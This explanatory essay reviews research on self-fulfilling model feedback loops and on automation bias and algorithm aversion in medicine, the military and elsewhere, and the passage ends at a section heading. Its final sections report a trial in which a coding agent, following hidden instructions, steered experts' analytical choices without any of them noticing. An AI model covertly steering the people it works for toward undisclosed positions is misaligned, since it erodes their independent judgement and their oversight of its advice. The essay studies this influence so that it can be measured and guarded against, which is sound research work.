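*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with six red balls and four blue ones, representing past crime records in two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the red neighbourhood's expected share of patrols stays at 60 per cent however long the process runs, so new records do not correct the original imbalance on average. When the red neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the blue one, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100 per cent.

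The proposed remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to patrol the place where it was found. Reports from residents also weaken the feedback loop, but don't eliminate it. Drug offences are close to the worst case because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. Burglary figures depend much less on where officers are.

In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) compared days when officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm with days when they patrolled places chosen by human analysts. The racial make-up of arrests didn't differ significantly. Two of the researchers had helped found the company that sold the software, but the random assignment of days makes the comparison hard to slant. The trial mostly doesn't test the feedback loop in which patrols produce the crime records that guide later patrols. The analysts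 also worked from past crime records, and a bias that accumulates over years might not appear in a day-to-day comparison.

### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

Traders have a direct financial reason to act on a model's output. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. In 1973, the year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced what happened to option prices as traders began to use the formula.

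The formula's inputs are the share price, the strike price, the time left until expiry, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price tends to move. Only volatility is not directly observable, so an analyst can run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility it implies. If market prices match the formula, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their strike prices.

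At first, option prices often differed substantially from those the formula gave. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor, looking for cheap options to buy and expensive ones to sell. Their trades pushed prices towards those on the sheets, and by the mid-1980s the two matched very closely. After the stock market crashed in October 1987, options that protect against a large fall cost much more than the formula implied, and the gap has persisted.

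MacKenzie concludes that using the formula helped make it true, but he takes a rival explanation seriously. The formula assumes that trading costs nothing and that traders can borrow freely. Trading became cheaper and borrowing easier during those years, which would have moved prices towards the formula's values even if no trader had used it. The traders' own accounts of how they worked are the best evidence for MacKenzie's view, but they can't show how much of the change the formula caused. The earlier fit did not last after 1987, so it was not a permanent fact about options.

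Option theory may have partly caused the crash. Many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory, which required them to sell as prices fell. When they all sold at once, they made the fall worse and helped produce the kind of sudden plunge that is practically impossible under the formula. MacKenzie calls this "counterperformativity", meaning that using a model makes the world less like the model.

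### Hospital models that look better as patients do worse

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer, and one-year survival is 40 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B. The treatment is unpleasant and scarce, so the hospital builds a model to predict survival and treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50 per cent. Doctors stop treating group A, and its survival falls to 15 per cent.

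The usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors is the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. With two groups, the calculation reduces to

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who are in B + share of deaths that are in A).

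With 100 patients in each group, the results are:

| | Everyone treated | Only group B treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 40 | 15 |
| Survivors in group B | 70 | 70 |
| Total deaths | 90 | 115 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The model now separates the groups much better because stopping treatment for group A has widened the gap in outcomes between them. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would see this as a success, even though 25 more of every 100 patients in group A died.

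The hospital needed to know who would benefit from treatment, but it mistakenly asked who would survive. Treatment had raised survival by 25 points in Group A and by perhaps 5 points, or not at all, in Group B. In a more realistic version of this example by van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for dying cancer patients with slow-growing tumours because those patients live longer. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

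A second common check is calibration, which compares predicted chances with what happens. This check would raise an alarm, at least at first, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival for group A and only 15 per cent survived. But the hospital's analysts might well conclude that the model had gone out of date and retrain it on recent patients. The new model would predict 15 per cent, and 15 per cent would survive. The alarm would stop, the case for treating group A would look even weaker, and no recent patient in the data would show that treatment used to save 25 more in every 100. (Mathematicians have studied more generally where repeated retraining leads.)

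In a related result, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has not changed outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after launch can therefore be a sign that the model is improving outcomes.

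Suppose instead that the hospital used to treat nobody, and that survival was 15 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B, assuming treatment does nothing for group B. The hospital then adopts a model and begins treating the patients at highest risk. Group A's survival rises to 40 per cent, but the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.65. A manager who relied on the AUC would withdraw the model, even though its use saved 25 more lives in every 100 patients in group A.

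These proofs cover a simple setting with two groups, one treatment and a previous policy of treating either everyone or nobody. They show that the problem can occur but don't establish how often it does. In simulations with treatments that helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme assumptions about the treatment. Doctors do use predictions in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* raises the same concern about a hypothetical rule for life support. If a hospital stopped offering an artificial lung to groups with a predicted survival below 10 per cent, it would never find out if better equipment improved their chances.

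An individual patient's record rarely shows whether a prediction caused a death. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some predictions change only how an outcome comes about. A patient whose doctors withdraw treatment because of a low score may die a day later of something that would have killed him anyway. His record looks the same as the record of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so only a comparison between groups can show the difference.

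### Held-out groups and randomised roll-outs

The most direct way to make that comparison is to withhold some people's predictions from whoever makes decisions about them. The hospital still calculates a score for every patient, but for a randomly chosen held-out group it stores the score without showing it to the doctor. Any difference in survival between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of showing the score. This method resembles the counterfactual oracle, a proposed AI that is graded only when nobody reads its answer.

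In the hospital example, a small held-out group would be enough. With 50 patients from group A in each arm, about 20 would survive in the held-out arm and 7 or 8 in the other arm, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The held-out patients would also solve the retraining problem, because a model trained only on them would keep predicting 40 per cent survival for group A.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 70 to 75 per cent, Wisconsin would have needed about 1,250 high-risk pupils in each arm, or more if it had randomised whole schools. It labelled roughly 7,000 pupils in each grade high risk every year. A trial enrolling a single year's pupils could therefore have given a much clearer answer than the state got from nearly a decade of using the system, although the state would have had to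 wait four years for the pupils to graduate.

Doctors who see scores for some patients may start treating their other patients differently, as the Dane County judges may have done. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomising which caregivers have access to the model. An organisation that intends to give everyone the model can still randomise the order in which offices or hospitals receive it, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Kentucky could have done this with its counties in 2011. Unlike a permanent held-out group, a random roll-out can't detect harm that develops after the last office receives the model, because no office is left for comparison.

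Withholding a prediction is ethically objectionable if the prediction helps people. The objection is weaker before anyone knows whether it helps, and in the hospital example the patients whose predictions were withheld were better off. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests studying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, which doesn't require withholding anything. But doctors probably make these exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their scores suggest, and such patients would have done better than the rest of group A anyway.

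When an experiment is impossible, analysts depend on what an organisation has recorded. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, argue that organisations should store each prediction alongside the outcome. Even with these records, if a model always gives the same score to people with the same characteristics, analysts generally can't tell whether the characteristics or the score led to the outcome. They can separate the two under certain conditions, such as when the predictions contain some randomness or come in a few distinct categories. The second condition made the cutoff studies in Virginia and Wisconsin possible.

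None of these methods works well when everyone shares the same outcome. A hospital can test the effect of a risk score by hiding it from half its doctors, but an exchange can't test the effect of the Black-Scholes option-pricing model this way, because all its traders share one market.

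## Experiments in which the machine's advice can be checked

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County received wrong scores only because of a software fault. In a laboratory, researchers can give wrong advice on purpose. They usually also know the right answer, so they can count how often participants follow bad advice and how often participants reject good advice.

### The standard design

Many of these experiments have the three steps that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes. A person makes a first judgement, sees the machine's advice, and then makes a final judgement. Comparing the two judgements shows how much the person's judgement changed.

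When the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

Suppose a doctor first estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 20 per cent, sees a prediction of 40 per cent, and settles on 30 per cent. The weight given to the prediction is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the prediction and 1 if the doctor adopted it.

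When the question has only two possible answers and the advice contradicts the person's first one, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Each kind of error then has its own rate:

automation bias = right answers abandoned for wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice

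algorithm aversion = wrong answers kept despite right advice / all wrong answers that met right advice.

People who follow every suggestion score 100 per cent on automation bias and 0 on algorithm aversion, and people who ignore every suggestion score the reverse. People who can tell good advice from bad score low on both. A single measure of trust would put them in the middle, along with people who follow advice at random.

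The design always provides advice, so researchers can't observe one form of automation bias, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### Why people check reliable machines less

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced automation bias in the 1990s, when most of the research was on pilots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked the bias to complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely as trust in it grows.

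Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named the opposite error "algorithm aversion" in 2015. People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may prefer human judgement even when the algorithm does better on average, according to the summary of the finding in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*.

More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, they are multitasking and their shift is nearly over.

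People can still end up accepting fewer mistakes with a more accurate machine, even if they check it less. Suppose one aid is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and its users accept 30 per cent of its mistakes. They accept 6 mistakes in every 100 cases. If a second aid is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases and its users accept 80 per cent of its mistakes, they accept 1.6 in every 100. But if the hospital buys a new scanner and the second aid starts to be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, its users will accept 16 mistakes in every 100 cases until they notice the change.

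### Doctors and wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment with mammograms that produced some of the highest error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

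The fall combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram. Without any suggestions, they would probably have scored somewhere between the two figures. The harm done by wrong advice, compared with no advice, is therefore likely to be smaller than the 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists.

Other medical studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that pooled several studies and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

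Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. The estimate matters because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again with predictions from an AI model. The researchers used a working model's actual predictions, including its errors. The model was highly accurate on about half the images.

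In 67 of 560 assisted judgements, the specialists moved their answer to the AI's side of the 25 per cent line. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have replaced a right answer. The rate must be higher than 7 per cent among cases in which the specialist was right at first and the AI was wrong.

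By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet it made the specialists' estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results can be true because the decision about the DNA test depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 25 per cent. Moving an estimate from 70 to 60 per cent may make it much more accurate without changing any decision, while moving it from 27 to 23 per cent can change the patient's treatment.

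Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. A specialist who judges the same image twice will sometimes give different answers, and no comparison group judged the images twice without the AI's help. The same problem affects the estimated weight the specialists gave the AI's prediction (0.44, against 0.55 for their own first estimate). A second look at an image tends to bring people closer to the truth, and so closer to any reasonably accurate prediction, even one they haven't seen. But this can't easily explain why the specialists also moved towards poor predictions, though less than towards better ones.

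In half the trials, the specialists had only ten seconds per image. They made 19 harmful reversals with the time limit and 19 without, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without. The weight they gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the limit. More experienced specialists relied on the prediction less.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

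The pathologists had to give an estimate, but people outside an experiment can often decline to answer. Someone who doesn't know whether a project will succeed can wait or look for more information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how an AI's answer affects this choice, in five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

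All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, participants who could ask the model declined to answer 6 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those without it.

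Later experiments added money. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The fourth experiment reminded them of this before every question, with these results:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
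| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 40 to 87 per cent. Some of the additional wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", but others replaced answers that participants would have got right on their own. Across the experiments, correct answers without money at stake fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

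Money helped a little. Participants asked for advice an average of 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. They still declined far less often than people without the AI. The result was similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does above the results in many search engines.

The AI's advice was usually wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants therefore can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know how unreliable it was, so delegating could still have been sensible. Someone who thought the AI had a 70 per cent chance of being right would expect to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents by copying its answer, and nothing by declining. That belief wasn't absurd, since newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments are good evidence of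 how completely people will substitute an AI's answer for their own uncertainty when they can't judge its accuracy. They don't show how people would behave with an AI that was usually right, or after they had seen it fail.

### Aircraft identification and the West Point cadets

Armies already use software to suggest targets, and several research teams have tested how people respond to such suggestions. The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

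Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also told them whether this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

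Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers, which happened 23 per cent of the time. Among people who received AI advice, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those who knew somewhat more 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among beginners, then overconfidence, then a better balance. But switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and this measure combines good switches with bad ones. An appendix gives some direct evidence. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background used AI advice more accurately.

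In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with the 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for the civilians.

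The 516 rounds appear to include those in which the AI was right, because 516 is about the expected total for the cadets' easy rounds with AI advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The ratio between the groups is similar to the earlier one, but these rates are a better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people.

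The denominator matters even more for algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues put at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But if the advice was right in about half the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections in about 258 rounds would mean that cadets rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change. If so, the aversion figures mostly measure agreement, and the comparison with automation bias is invalid.

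The finding that cadets showed less automation bias seems more reliable, but military training may not be the reason. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Civilians who were guessing had good reason to follow any advice. The difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes.

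Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly completed extensive testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it couldn't improve the cadets' answers here because the researchers had made the tested and untested advisers wrong equally often.

### Israeli soldiers and strike decisions

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact, whereas *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested decisions about whether to attack. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system for choosing targets.

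The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarises the results in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He writes that the gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In the study's abstract, the researchers claim only that explanations reduced the aversion to the system.

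These experiments had no right answer to compare with the participants' decisions. If the system's information was as good as the officers', the lower approval rate counts as algorithm aversion, because the participants treated equally good evidence differently. It doesn't show that they rejected strikes they should have approved, because they may instead have approved too many of the strikes that officers recommended.

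A gap between two sources also can't rule out automation bias as the pathology experiment measured it. Soldiers might trust a machine less than they trust an officer and still approve most of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to plant errors in the system's recommendations, such as a photograph that doesn't match the stated address, and count how many participants notice them.

### Why the results differ

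How much reason people have to think carefully depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Shereshevsky points out that earlier research found people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, and an imagined airstrike has higher stakes than a film quiz. The kind of question also matters. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned whether it understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Someone with that view might still trust the same computer to identify an aircraft.

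Many participants also have little reason to do the task well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's online task market, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In the four that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own jobs. Some studies of experts doing such tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. The mammogram experiment is a large exception, though its radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

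Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels. People corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In the aircraft experiment, comparing a wing with a picture took seconds, whereas an analyst checking a real target might have to request another drone flight.

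The cadets had a low error rate under the three-step design, which probably lowers the rate of automation bias because it makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Many real systems show their recommendation first, and the user may never form an independent view.

Finally, all the decisions about enemy aircraft and airstrikes were hypothetical. Real stakes might make people more careful, but fatigue and a long queue of cases could have the opposite effect. Evidence from actual wars is scarce and disputed. Early news reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, described operators with only seconds to judge each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of certainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision before any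 operator saw a target, and an experiment on operators would not have detected it.

### Steering by multiplying the options

All these experiments measure how someone responds to a given piece of advice. Shereshevsky sees a greater danger in how many more targets software can supply. In an argument he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, he notes that the laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but don't require it. Armies leave many alone, sometimes out of moral or practical restraint and sometimes because they can't find them all. In his example, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system identifies 50 a day.

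The system would produce 18,250 targets in a year. Suppose officers approved 90 per cent of the analysts' 100 targets but distrusted the machine so much that they approved only 10 per cent of its targets. They would carry out 90 strikes on the analysts' targets and 1,825 on the machine's. An experiment that presented one target at a time would find strong algorithm aversion, although the number of strikes had risen about twentyfold. This could happen even if every strike were lawful and every officer exercised independent judgement.

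Software can also narrow the choice, as when a military staff considers only the plans a language model drafted. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft are running low on fuel when an AI highlights a single building. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly think that ranked target lists "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

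Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical. Good evidence supports one part of it, the growth in capacity. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Whether extra capacity leads to extra destruction is much less certain. An army may run short of bombs before it runs short of targets, and it could use the saved time to check each target more carefully. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state fighting a bitterly hostile enemy would cause much less destruction without such systems.

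Researchers could test part of the claim by giving some teams a list of 10 possible targets and others a list of 200, applying the same rules to both, and comparing the total number of strikes and the expected civilian deaths. In the standard design, the researcher fixes the number of cases, so this kind of steering can't appear in the results.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest legal remedies. One is to presume that a strike is unlawful if it relies on such software and the expected harm to civilians exceeds a fixed limit. Another is to permit these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that somebody would have to define "high value" and that the rule could give the defending side a reason to hide its forces among civilians.

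### Tested remedies for over-reliance

The remedy with the simplest logic is to make people decide before they see the advice, one of several methods researchers call cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which it reduced over-reliance. But it takes extra time, and people who have committed to an answer may be harder to correct when the machine is right. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people follow wrong advice (automation bias) and how often they reject correct advice (algorithm aversion). A remedy that halves the first but doubles the second makes decisions worse wherever the machine corrects more mistakes than it causes.

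Suppose that in 1,000 cases, people who always followed the advice would correct 150 mistakes and spoil 50 right answers. With automation bias at 40 per cent and aversion at 20 per cent, people spoil 20 right answers and miss 30 corrections, making 50 errors. After the remedy, bias is 20 per cent and aversion is 40 per cent. People then spoil 10 right answers but miss 60 corrections, making 70 errors.

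Small differences in how a prompt makes people think can also affect how many errors they miss. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts with people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts. Those given a prompt called "Assumptions" missed the fewest errors, and those given one called "WhatIf" missed the most. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and no other pair of prompts differed reliably.

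Older research gives some support to making people answerable for the result. According to *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, participants in flight simulators showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Teaching them about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system's advice also helped. Crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, which is discouraging for organisations that rely on a second signature as a safeguard. The small payments in the film experiments also made people somewhat more careful, though most of the AI's effect remained.

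Information about a system's reliability could help people decide when to follow it. The cadets' response to the description of an adviser's testing suggests that some people will use such information. Among the wider public, it raised the rate of switching by only about 2 percentage points, and the effect was weakest among people who already distrusted AI. A general statement about testing also doesn't show users which answers are wrong. To help them judge individual answers, the system would have to attach a well-calibrated probability to each one, and users would have to know how to use it.

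Explanations have a mixed record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, in a discussion of medical AI, that they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In the Israeli experiments, extra detail made soldiers as willing to approve strikes recommended by the system as those recommended by officers. That is an improvement only if the system deserved as much trust as the officers did.

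According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. For example, if an aircraft-recognition system pointed to the wing tip it had based its answer on, the user could check that wing tip. Links to sources work similarly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. It also describes Tim Miller's proposal that systems present the evidence for and against each possible answer and recommend none.

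Remedies that depend on checking are hard to apply to forecasts. When an AI explains why a company will go bankrupt next year, a reader can verify the figures for the company's debts and sales. But the reader needs to know whether those figures will lead to bankruptcy, and nobody can check that until the year is over.

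## An experiment in which several answers are defensible

Many decisions, unlike bankruptcy forecasts, can't be checked against an outcome, because several choices are reasonable and no later event will show that one of them was a mistake. For example, a city that closes firehouses can aim for the lowest average response time or for similar protection in every district, and it couldn't determine which aim to prefer even from perfect data on fires.

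Automation bias has no meaning when both options are defensible, because no advice is wrong and researchers have no mistakes to count. The same is true of algorithm aversion. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that research on overreliance generally assumes a known correct answer, because without one nobody can say how much reliance would be appropriate.

Strategic and policy decisions often have several defensible answers. Edwin Paxson's ranking of bombers changed with the denominator he chose, and his colleagues at RAND never found a denominator that everyone had to accept. Statistical analysis also leaves room for different answers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 73 research teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.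 Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Researchers can still measure a machine's influence on such choices if they decide at random which option it favours. For a choice between A and B,

effect of the lean = share choosing A when the machine favours A − share choosing A when it favours B.

If the machine has no influence, the two shares will be equal apart from chance, whatever people think of A and B.

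### The Greenfields trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues ran an experiment of this type, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. The analyst directed the agent in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, under this division of labour, the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

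Participants acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They received data on the farms and had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

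Along the way each participant faced four analytical decisions, which the data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists together with the recommendation:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
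| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either column. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled farms with that of other farms, after allowing for known differences such as size. But farmers who were better in ways the data don't record may have been keener to sign up. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed, which removes any fixed advantage, but it gives the wrong answer if the enrolled farms would have improved faster anyway. A board that cares about total output should give large farms more weight, and one that cares about the typical member should count every farm equally.

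For each participant and each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, as the German site KIberblick explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). None of the participants guessed that the agent had these instructions.

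On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They chose the other option 14 per cent of the time, so the effect of the lean was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per cent, participants would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's.

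The researchers registered their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan is supposed to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result, and late registration weakens that protection. The delay matters little for an effect of 72 points, but more for the trial's smaller effects.

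### From the analytical choices to the recommendation

The agent's slant on the final recommendation had a much weaker effect, moving the choice between rolling out and discontinuing by 17 points (p = 0.069; 95 per cent range roughly −1 to 35). The trial was too small to tell whether the slant had no effect or a substantial one. The trial also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this too could easily have been chance (p = 0.110).

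By that stage, participants had an estimate and knew what the board wanted, which left them less room to choose. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. Suppose the advisory service raised yields by 6 per cent per hectare, and enrolled farms also spent 4 per cent more per hectare. The gain per hectare is 6 per cent, which is above the board's threshold, but the gain per unit of cost is 1.06 / 1.04 − 1, or about 2 per cent, which is below it. An agent that has persuaded the analyst to use one measure or the other can therefore influence the recommendation without discussing it.

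In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, Herdagdelen and colleagues used the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions to predict each participant's recommendation. Their predictions were right for 82 per cent of participants, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Coin flips decided which way the agent leaned, regardless of what anybody believed, so if the leans really predict the recommendation, the agent must have influenced it. Predicting the recommendations from the participants' own choices would have proved little, since someone who liked the programme might have picked methods that favoured it. How well the leans predict the recommendation is less certain. The predictions were right for only about ten more people than guessing would have been. With 50 participants and 16 possible combinations of four leans, a prediction rule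 can also pick up patterns that would not recur in a new sample.

An organisation that checked only whether the agent had pushed a particular recommendation would therefore have missed most of its influence.

### What participants noticed

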